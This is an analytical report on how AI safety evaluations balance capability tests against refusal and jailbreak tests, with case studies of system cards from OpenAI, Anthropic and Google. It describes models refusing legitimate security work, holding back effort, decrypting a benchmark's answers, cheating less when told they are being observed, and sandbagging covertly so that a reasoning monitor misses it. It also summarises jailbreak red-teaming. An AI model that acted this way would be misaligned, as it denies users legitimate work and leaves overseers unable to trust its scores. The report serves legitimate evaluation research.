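### Answers that lose quality

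An answer correctly counted as harmful may still be worse than the one the model could have given without the attack. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) introduced the term "jailbreak tax" for this loss of quality and measured it on questions with known answers, including mathematics problems that researchers had trained models to refuse. The loss varied greatly, even between attacks that got past refusals equally often, and more capable models lost about as much as weaker ones.

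Zhu and colleagues got a different result when they tried 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on newer Claude models answering multiple-choice questions about biology and other sciences. For each jailbreak and set of questions, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, with maximum reasoning, lost only 7.7%. Weaker models often failed because they could not understand the more complicated requests, which suggests that the protection from this loss of accuracy will shrink further as models improve.

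If an attacker's chance of success falls in proportion to accuracy, a 33.1% loss of accuracy would reduce the determined attacker's risk in the invented example from 19% to about 13%, while a 7.7% loss would reduce it only to about 18%.

The best attacks may reduce a model's accuracy even less. The automated attack that got past Anthropic's filters reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. Attacks that were harder for the filters to catch did not degrade the answers more. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that safety cases not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

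Longer tasks could be an exception. Jailbreaks generally reduced performance more on questions that required reasoning than on questions of fact. In a preliminary experiment where a version of Opus 4.6 worked on a task as an agent, a selection of jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%. For such tasks, counting only how often a model complies could still greatly overstate the danger.

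### Refusing too much

Testers also need to measure over-refusal, how often the model declines harmless requests, because it tends to rise with refusals of harmful ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.836 between models' rankings on the two measures, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

A stricter filter can block many legitimate requests for each harmful answer it prevents, even when the percentages look small. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it cuts the share of harmful requests answered from 2% to 1% but raises the share of legitimate requests blocked from 1% to 5%. If there are 1,000 legitimate requests for every harmful one, the filter blocks 4,000 more legitimate requests for each harmful answer it prevents. A developer might accept this for questions about making biological weapons, but probably not for ordinary questions about computer security.

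Over-refusal also makes attack success rates harder to interpret. In Franco's tests, Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of the single rewordings and adaptive attacks, while Fable 5 replied to 56.1%. Among the adaptive attacks that got any reply, 10.1% succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 9.7% against Fable 5. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against these attacks came mainly from declining more often.

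That advantage still protects against attackers, because they get nothing from an empty reply. But Franco sent only harmful requests, so the study can't show whether Fable 5 was good at recognising attacks or would have turned away many legitimate users too.

Jones and colleagues measured both sides in their hacking tests. They calculated a model's usefulness to security professionals as

usefulness = share of tasks it can solve × share of legitimate tasks it does not refuse

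By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 because it refused every task on the harmless practice server that looked like a real website. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% of those tasks and scored 74%, the highest of the eight models, but it also refused almost none of the tasks on real websites. Jones and colleagues attribute its high score to a general tendency not to refuse hacking tasks, rather than to skill at telling legitimate tasks from attacks.

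## Can the model's own behaviour distort both results?

Jones and colleagues counted refusals separately from failures in their hacking tests. Otherwise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have appeared to have no hacking skill. A model can also do worse work without openly refusing, or behave differently because it recognises a test. Giving the model more tokens and tools may not correct any of these errors.

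### Refusals scored as failures

When a grader gives a refusal the same 0 as a failed attempt, the effect on the overall score depends on how often the model refuses. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on the stages of breaking into deliberately vulnerable web systems and counted 6 refusals in 648 runs. Even if all six had succeeded instead, the success rate would have risen by only 0.9 percentage points. Refusals that rare can't explain the models' low scores, which averaged about 0.25 out of 1 for choosing the next step of an attack and for writing the code to carry it out.

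Strong filters in a product can make the underlying model look much less capable than it is. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5's filters pass hacking requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on skills such as developing exploits, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. Someone who tested only Fable 5 would conclude that Anthropic's newest model was no better at hacking than Opus 4.8.

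Testers can handle refusals in several ways. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 40 and refuses 20.

| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Score | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | The model would have failed all 20 |
| Exclude them | 50% | The model would have solved them as often as the other tasks |
| Count them as successes | 60% | The model would have solved all 20 |
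| Rerun them | 40–60% | The model refuses partly by chance |
| Use a helpful-only model | 40–60% | Removing refusals left the model's abilities unchanged |

Excluding refusals can bias the result, because the model may refuse the most harmful tasks, which the test most needs to cover. Counting refusals as successes, which METR allows for spurious failures, is the cautious choice for a release decision.

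Rerunning takes little effort and works if refusals are partly random. If the model refuses each of the 20 tasks half the time, up to three more runs of each will leave only two or three without an attempt. If it always refuses them, rerunning won't help, and the tester needs a helpful-only model to learn more. A tester without one can still publish the number of refusals and give the score as a range, here 40% to 60%.

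### Failures without a visible refusal

Counting refusals doesn't detect a model that does poor work without refusing. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) looked for this by comparing four open models with versions that other people had altered to refuse less. Each version attempted 30 security tasks five times in a sealed-off environment. The tasks included finding a planted flaw in code and checking that a repair worked.

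| Model | Success rate, original | Success rate, altered to refuse less |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Neither version of the larger Gemma model refused anything, so a tester who counted only refusals would have found no problem. The original read the right files but named the relevant part of the code about half as often as the altered version.

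The original Gemma models may be holding back on security work, but the altered versions may also simply be better at it, since whoever made them could have changed more than their refusals. David and Gervais found similar gaps between the two versions of each model on ordinary coding tasks, where the model had no reason to hold back. On a subset of the security tasks, the original 31B model still failed all 50 runs after being told that the work was authorised and defensive.

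The other two models did worse after alteration. Qwen's drop was small enough to be chance. The altered Llama model was much worse at using the test's tools, which caused 124 of its 150 runs to fail, compared with 35 for the original. An evaluator who used the altered model as a stand-in for a helpful-only model would have underestimated the original's capabilities.

### What helpful-only models leave in place

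Developers can make helpful-only models more carefully than outsiders can alter open models, but they still need to check that the result is as capable as the released model. In the AISI-led sandbagging study, training models not to refuse also lowered most of their scores. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5 in its expert red teaming and several of its biology tests. It expected this version to be about as capable as the final model in the ways that matter for risk, but did not compare the two directly.

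Helpful-only training may also leave some reluctance behind. Anthropic used another of its models, Mythos Preview, to look for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance in 2,440 transcripts of capability tests. Of these, 1,700 came from a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 working on biology tasks. A researcher read the nine transcripts that Mythos Preview had flagged. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing but went ahead. In two, it wrote that it would not try very hard at one part of a task, getting past DNA suppliers' screening. In the ninth, the model decided against a way of gaming the test.

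Anthropic concluded that this reluctance probably had no significant effect on its results. The hesitation did not seem to make the model's work materially worse, and the model usually pointed out the weaknesses in that work. Some of the most important tests also used harmless tasks, which gave the model no reason to hold back.

That is reasonable evidence that open reluctance was rare, but Mythos Preview could only flag reluctance that showed up in the transcripts. Both cases of reduced effort came from the same kind of task, so a low average across 1,700 transcripts doesn't show that the score for that task was accurate.

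### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Outside testers who have only the public product must work out from its replies why it failed. In June 2026, Anthropic briefly made this impossible for one kind of task. Fable 5 still answered restricted requests for help with developing advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them, but Anthropic deliberately made those answers less effective. Anthropic wrote in the system card that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user", as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out. By contrast, when a request about hacking or biology triggered the filters, the user saw a notice that a weaker model would answer.

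Anthropic said that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that the restriction would avoid helping those most willing to break them. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, objected that outside evaluators could not tell whether the model had failed at a task or Anthropic had blocked it. Even if the estimate is right, this objection still applies, because a test of a model's skill at AI development might consist almost entirely of the affected requests. Evaluators use these tests to judge whether a model could speed up AI development dangerously, so a hidden restriction could make the model look safer than it was.

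Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. Willison quotes its apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". He welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

According to the revised system card, flagged requests in Anthropic's apps now go to the latest Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. The API blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason. Developers can choose to have another model answer instead, and the response then shows that the model was switched.

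Outside testers can now count blocked requests separately, but they still can't find out how well Fable 5 would have done on them. Some of the blocked requests may also be harmless, because Anthropic says it put broad coverage ahead of precision to launch Fable 5 sooner.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test could make itself look safer by underperforming in capability evaluations and refusing more in refusal tests. In the two-hurdle example, if recognition halved both the chance of getting an answer and the chance of success given an answer, the estimated risk would be a quarter of the true risk.

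There is better evidence that recognising a test makes models more cautious than that it makes them look less capable. Anthropic studied the effect of this recognition on Mythos 5 by weakening three patterns in the model's internal activity related to it. The 200 simulated scenarios used were chosen partly because they often led the model to mention that it suspected a test. Weakening one of the patterns made the model mention tests less and misbehave somewhat more, including cooperating more with harmful requests. In the transcripts that changed most, the model's reasoning often still included a concern, but the model went ahead anyway.

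The other two patterns had smaller and less consistent effects. Weakening unrelated patterns sometimes changed misbehaviour by a similar amount, so recognition may explain only part of the increase. Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons stayed rare in every version of the experiment. The results suggest that tests may overstate how often a model declines harmful requests in general, but they don't show this for the most dangerous requests.

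Some tests will probably always look suspicious to a model. Anthropic found more signs that the model recognised the test in scenarios that looked more contrived or alarming, such as one where an assistant tries to buy weapons-grade nuclear material. If the model would be just as suspicious of a similar real request, its behaviour in the test may still be a good guide. Anthropic can't yet check this, because it has no reliable source of comparable real conversations.

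In capability tests, Anthropic found no worrying sandbagging by the final Mythos 5. A model that recognises it is being tested can also score higher. In one of the biology tests, the helpful-only model justified helping partly by reasoning that it was in an evaluation. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a more direct route, in which Opus 4.6 recognised a public test of finding obscure information online and decrypted the answers.

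*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. The study looked at how the models behave when they come across a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. Unexpectedly, all six had lower success rates in the evaluations, so the tests made them look less safe than they were.

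The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Stating the correct objective raised success rates substantially, and stating an incorrect one lowered them. For example, a model that thinks a test is about finishing the job might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use.

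These results show how agents respond to warnings and restrictions, but not whether recognising a test lowers their capability scores. A model that behaves less safely in a test could either try its hardest at a hacking exercise or deliberately fail it. To find out, researchers would have to vary what a model believes about a capability test and compare its scores.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the LessWrong user peralice (2026), reports an informal experiment in an environment designed to tempt models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These findings may be compatible with OpenAI's result, despite seeming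 to contradict it, because the sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured. Fable 5.2 may therefore have been responding to the objective, as OpenAI's models did. The result is tentative and comes from a single environment.

Knowing how often a model recognises a test is not enough to correct the result. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, signs of test recognition were linked to a specific choice or action in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether recognition made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the results up or down.

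### Reporting results with and without safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should publish results both with and without safeguards.

Considering both results can lead a developer to a different decision than considering only one. A model that has dangerous capabilities but reliably refuses to use them may be safe to offer through a controlled service, but the developer should not release the weights and must protect them from theft. If a model answers harmful requests but lacks dangerous capabilities, it may be safe for now, but the developer needs better safeguards before releasing a more capable model.

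Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models. They had no helpful-only versions of these models, so they estimated the models' knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the released models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe.

| Model | Accuracy on the chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
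|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Knowledge tests alone make GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky, and refusal tests alone make o1 look as safe as the last two models. With limits of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance, GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 might be safe to offer as a service. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of the work, that these limits are arbitrary.

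The example also shows why publishing both results doesn't solve the problem of unequal effort. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe even with their weights released. But multiple-choice questions are a light test of capability, and anyone who downloaded the weights could fine-tune the model. The researchers themselves treat such scores as lower bounds, recommend a safety margin, and ask developers to test how easily people can get around the safeguards.

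Bowen and colleagues reviewed company practice in early 2025 and found that developers rarely reported both results. OpenAI did so for o1, with detailed figures. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 for dangerous capabilities, but didn't define the term or report how well the safeguards worked. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards and wrote that refusals had increased, without giving a rate. Meta stated in one sentence that it had found Llama 3.1 gave malicious actors no meaningful help, but didn't make clear which version it had tested. In Meta's separate hacking tests, models described as having no guardrails still refused some requests. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of its V3 model, and Alibaba published only a brief one for Qwen-2.

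Outside evaluators, including METR and the UK's institute, had mostly tested models with safeguards on, possibly because they lacked access to other versions. Bowen and colleagues therefore recommend giving government agencies access to helpful-only models and confidentially sharing any details too sensitive to publish.

Parts of the review are now out of date. Anthropic's June 2026 system card covers a helpful-only version, Mythos 5 and the protected Fable 5, and labels each test with the model it used.

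One objection to the proposal is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, either inability or control. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal results help the developer prepare for more capable models, and that capability results help it plan for when someone gets past the safeguards.

Another objection is that a helpful-only model is dangerous, and a developer that makes one only for testing gives attackers something new to steal. Bowen and colleagues accept this, but think developers can manage the risk by restricting access to the model and securing it well.

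## Do published safety reports show the imbalance?

When a developer publishes results both with and without safeguards, readers can look for the imbalance by comparing how hard the developer tried in each kind of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 give many of the details needed for this comparison. The table's entries for Google and for DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, are older. They come from a 2025 comparison in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, listed the elicitation methods that eight developers had reported.

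| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek: R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests: tools | Source code, debuggers and Python; web access in some tests; up to 64 subagents in the longest | — | Yes, in hacking tests | None mentioned |
| Capability tests: limits | A token cap on one hacking test, value not stated | 300 turns on ExploitBench | Runs of 45 minutes or 2 hours in AI research tests | None mentioned |
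| Capability tests: attempts | Up to 5 on public hacking tests | — | 10–50 in hacking tests | None mentioned |
| Capability tests: fine-tuning | Helpful-only version in some biology tests | Helpful-only version in several biology tests | None listed | None mentioned |
| Refusal tests: source of requests | Real conversations, and attacks written by AI models | Anthropic's own list, covering 16 policy areas | — | — |
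| Refusal tests: attempts | One set of fixed attacks, and adaptive attacks at several budgets | One message per request in the main test | — | — |
| Refusal tests: adaptive testing | Automated attackers and four outside firms | Longer conversations, plus internal and outside attacks on the hacking safeguards | — | — |
| Refusal tests: expert hours | Not stated | — | — | — |

A dash means only that the table has no entry. Neither a dash nor "not stated" is evidence that a developer made little effort.

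The table can't show which kind of test got more effort, because turns in a hacking exercise and hours of an expert's time have no common unit. More useful questions are which result the developer's case for release depends on, and how hard the developer tried to prove that result wrong. For Astra, the answers differ for hacking, biology and AI research.

### Astra's hacking tests

OpenAI made a serious effort to find out how good Astra was at hacking, even though its case for releasing the model doesn't depend on Astra being weak at it. On ExploitBench, OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each of 41 known flaws and pooled the results. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI thinks Astra's memory of old flaws may have inflated this score. In one task, the model couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled and used a different one.

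In the longest tests, Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system that are both widely used and well protected. It had web access and could run up to 64 subagents, and the experts supervising it were not allowed to give it any ideas. It broke into one version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

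The security company Irregular, an outside tester, ran Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, without public internet access. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own tests made Astra look more dangerous than Irregular's did, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a developer trying to get a low score. However, OpenAI and Irregular used different targets, so their set-ups may not explain the difference.

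OpenAI also put heavy effort into attacking the safeguards. One part of its automated red teaming used about 200,000 GPU-hours, or one GPU running for 23 years. That figure includes only the computing power used for Astra's replies, not the attackers'. Many of the attackers could also see Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't see. They found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

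Four outside firms also attacked the safeguards, and could see which stage had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to get past OpenAI's policies and leave the model able to do the task. For hacking, that meant doing well on ExploitBench. This sensibly connects the two kinds of test, because it measures what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. It might miss a jailbreak that is useful only for simpler crimes.

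There is therefore no sign that OpenAI elicited Astra's hacking skills thoroughly and then tested its safeguards lightly. But the card doesn't include the experts' hours, so nobody can compare the result with the UK AI Security Institute's figure of 7 hours to jailbreak an earlier model's biology safeguards.

### A flattering comparison

Some of the card's refusal rates are much weaker evidence than the red teaming. In one case, OpenAI tested each model without the product's filters, using a fixed set of attacks.

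| Share of fixed attacks resisted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Hacking | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The attacks came from AI models that OpenAI had instructed to get past earlier GPT models, so the set is full of requests that the older models answer. A new model with as many weaknesses, but different ones, would also do much better than Sol on this set. OpenAI warns that the older models' scores don't represent their performance in real use, and the same caution applies to the size of Astra's improvement.

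Half of the attacks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data. This is a good check on whether Astra had merely learned to recognise its training attacks, but it doesn't remove the bias that comes from choosing attacks aimed at older models.

OpenAI's adaptive test avoids most of this problem, because the attackers respond to Astra's own answers over several turns. The scoring is also strict, since a model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of the attacker's n attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, against attackers quite different from those used in training.

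### Biology: one threshold assumed, another ruled out

OpenAI treats Astra as having reached its High threshold in biology, which concerns help for novices. OpenAI calls this a precaution that laboratory trials might later show to be unnecessary. Astra passed the threshold on three of four tests when OpenAI counted refusals as successes.

| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Score with refusals as failures | Score with refusals as successes |
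|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Mistakes in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Mistakes in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The result of the test of hands-on knowledge depended on how refusals were counted. The test has 60 questions, so the scores correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals. Leaving out the refusals would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold. Astra would have looked safe only if refusals had been counted as failures.

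Counting refusals as successes also makes a model look more capable and dangerous than it is, and the error grows as the model refuses more. OpenAI attributes most of the large rises in adjusted scores to Astra's safety training rather than to greater skill in biology.

Once a developer assumes that a model has crossed a threshold, under-eliciting the model no longer affects that decision. This is a good answer to the complaint that developers use weak tests to avoid strong safeguards, but only for thresholds they treat as crossed. OpenAI's next biology threshold, Critical, covers models that can help experts develop dangerous new threats or can do all the engineering without human intervention. For this threshold, OpenAI relies on Astra not being capable enough to cross it.

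Astra scored below the Critical threshold on all four current tests, which ask for predictions about biological data, such as how changes to a protein affect its function. OpenAI provided suitable tools, including Python and web search in one test and specialised biology models in another. It also ran a helpful-only version of Astra on three of the tests. That version's scores were similar to Astra's, so refusals probably don't explain the low results.

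But the effort behind these results is hard to judge. The card doesn't give the number of attempts or the token limits, and it mentions no fine-tuning on the tasks themselves, which OpenAI had tried in biology before releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI also calls the thresholds preliminary. It based the thresholds for three of the tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and says setting them was difficult.

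Astra's score of 0.0% on a test that OpenAI is retiring looks more like a problem with the test than a lack of skill. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and exactly one was right. The helpful-only version also scored 0.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Picking one candidate at random would score about 20%, but OpenAI didn't tell the models that only one was right. Some unfinished versions of Astra inferred this from the name of a setting in the test software, which is one reason OpenAI is retiring the test.

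Outside testing also suggests that OpenAI's tests may miss some of Astra's improvement. On the one Critical test that OpenAI kept from earlier cards, Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, asked Astra and Sol to reproduce biological AI models from published papers. Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, and Sol reached 69%. The two tests measure different skills, and SecureBio found no improvement on some of its knowledge tests, so these results don't show that Astra is close to Critical.

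Low scores are also weaker evidence of low capability if a model can underperform without anyone noticing. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading the model's reasoning detected less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it held back in the real tests.

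For novel biological threats, the card therefore doesn't show whether the capability evaluations or the refusal tests got less effort. A mistake in the capability evaluations could be serious, because OpenAI designed its present safeguards mainly around novices. The company worries less about a single answer getting past one layer because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help, but an expert might need less.

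SecureBio also tested the safeguards and got less reassuring results than OpenAI did. Astra's protected version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. In OpenAI's biology tests, the model without filters responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests and 97.0% of dual-use requests, which could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The most likely explanation is that SecureBio and OpenAI disagree about what a model should refuse, or chose requests of different difficulty. SecureBio also notes that answers other than refusals vary in risk. Still, anyone who saw only OpenAI's figures would think refusals were more consistent than they were in SecureBio's tests.

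### AI research and smaller models

OpenAI also concluded that Astra does not reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion depends almost entirely on the capability tests, because refusals matter much less when the main concern is not a stranger making a harmful request.

Some of these tests are demanding. One uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research that took experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to fixing 32 of them. OpenAI says this is below its threshold for High but doesn't give the threshold in the text. In another test, Astra has to improve a small language model by training it further. OpenAI used a reduced version with a time limit of five hours instead of ten, so the result may understate what Astra can do.

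The card also shows how one capability result can reduce later testing. OpenAI did not run the Critical biology tests on GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model released after Astra, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test. This is a reasonable way to save effort if both models were elicited equally well. But if Luna was elicited less well, its scores could be too low, and OpenAI would then have skipped the tests that might reveal the error.

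### Anthropic's cards and risk reports

Anthropic's case for its September models has the same structure. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, so Fable 5.1 needs safeguards, and the case for it here is a control argument. For new weapons Anthropic makes an inability argument, judging "with some uncertainty" that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop one. Its newer models are still divided into a protected public version and a less restricted one (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

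In the September card, the main refusal test sends each harmful request once, while ExploitBench allows up to 300 turns. For ordinary harmful requests, the refusal test clearly involves less elicitation effort.

Anthropic may still have tested its most important safeguards thoroughly. The main refusal test leaves out the filters, which Anthropic relies on heavily to prevent hacking and biological misuse. The card also covers longer conversations and attempts by staff and outsiders to break the hacking safeguards. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. How reassuring this is depends on how long skilled people looked for one, so the direction of any imbalance in hacking and biology remains unclear.

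How developers interpret an ambiguous result can also matter more than how much effort they put into the test, so two developers that put in equal effort can reach different decisions. In a test of covert influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and measures effects on simulated people. Those are good reasons not to trust the score, but OpenAI also thought two of its biology tests might have become too easy, and it still treated Astra as High as a precaution.

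Anthropic also publishes longer risk reports that cover several models. *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists reasons the company's case on misaligned models could be wrong. For example, the models may have stronger hidden capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. The report also updates the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons, so its result is harder to compare with earlier reports.

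A jailbreak test can also miss a problem with a safeguard entirely, because it measures how well a filter works while it is running, not whether it has been running everywhere it should. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on that report, says that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the models that filter dangerous requests and answers. The company then raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

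The blogger also reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had become saturated, with models now scoring too high for the tests to distinguish between them. More elicitation won't help with that. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence.

### Google and the developers that gave no details

The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' reports with an EU code of practice that asks for state-of-the-art elicitation. It found some details about elicitation for three of them.

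| Developer and model | Elicitation reported for capability tests |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits, tools and scaffolds; five attempts on some virology tasks; prompts revised after reading failures; helpful-only versions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Tools; 12 attempts at hacking exercises; helpful-only training, scaffolds and prompting "where relevant" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tools and scaffolds; 10–50 attempts at hacking exercises; several ways of dividing time in AI research tests; varied prompts |
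| Meta, Llama 4 | None mentioned |
| xAI, Grok-4 | None mentioned |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None mentioned |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | None mentioned |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned |

Google's report had some of the most specific numbers. Its AI research tests used either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of 2 hours, about 32 hours in total either way. Google therefore tried both many short attempts and fewer long ones, as a determined attacker could. The Astra card is a clear improvement on OpenAI's GPT-5 report because it states which tests used a helpful-only version, which the GPT-5 report didn't.

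The comparison covers only elicitation in capability tests, so it can't show whether Google's refusal tests were easier or harder. It also predates Google's newer models. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind says it used published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own judgement to work out which kinds of attacker to worry about. It calls the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain. That uncertainty makes it hard to decide how much effort a test should represent, even when the developer reports every setting.

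Google has also made its decisions less dependent on one threshold. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of its latest rules, the company now also tracks some risks at a lower level, when they are significant but not yet critical. Reaching that level triggers a proportionate assessment and safeguards. Like the company's safety buffers, this can make up for a small elicitation gap but not a large one.

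For the other five developers, the direction of the imbalance can't be determined. "None mentioned" could mean that a developer ran no such tests, ran them badly, or ran them well and published nothing. Meta, for example, said it had tested Llama 4 for biological and hacking capabilities but did not publish the results.

The missing details matter most for companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai that release their models' weights. Attackers can train away such a model's refusals, so the developer needs to show that the model isn't dangerous without them. The institute did not find the evidence needed to show this, but that doesn't mean these models were dangerous.

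### Large gaps in 2025

The best examples of under-elicitation by leading developers are from around the same time. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24 on a subset of the RE-Bench research tasks. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same subset. The difference between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

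Google DeepMind allowed one attempt on its only test of AI research skills and reported a score of about 0.15. When it recalculated the result to give the same model several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed only one attempt on their AI research tasks. Anthropic had earlier planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, reasoning that a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved a lot with little work.

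Developers also explained their thresholds poorly. OpenAI concluded that its models lacked dangerous hacking skills because they did not do well enough on professional-level exercises, but it did not say what score would have been high enough. One model had solved 70% of the exercises without internet access. In biology, several OpenAI models matched or beat human experts' scores, but the company did not explain why the models were still below the threshold. By contrast, the Astra card gives a numerical threshold for each of its main biology tests.

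Critics picked these examples because the elicitation looked poor, and the companies published too little for anyone to take a representative sample. Like Meta's hacking tests, the examples show that the gaps can be very large, but not how common large gaps were. Anthropic warned that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so differences in the tasks or the computing set-up may explain some of the gap between 0.21 and 0.51. Such differences are less likely to explain Google's change from 0.15 to 0.72, because the company rescored its own test.

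All of these cases concern capability tests. They support the claim that developers under-elicited dangerous capabilities, but they don't show that the same developers chose easy requests for their refusal tests.

### Secrecy and outside access

Developers can't safely publish everything about these tests. The safeguards section of the Astra card summarises an internal report that includes details useful to attackers. OpenAI also withholds the names of the software that Astra broke into, because some systems may still be vulnerable. It hasn't published the scenarios it uses to test its biology safeguards either, but it shared them with a few trusted outsiders.

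These are good reasons to keep attack methods and unfixed flaws secret, but much weaker reasons to withhold a token limit, the number of attempts or the hours experts spent. An attacker would learn little from these figures, but readers need them to judge what a low score means.

Outside evaluators can check some of what the public can't. For Astra, they had more access than FAR.AI found evaluators had in early 2025. SecureBio tested a helpful-only version and ran its capability tests with the filters off. The firms looking for jailbreaks also had more information than ordinary users. But these results appear in OpenAI's own card, and OpenAI judged the jailbreaks by criteria it set itself.

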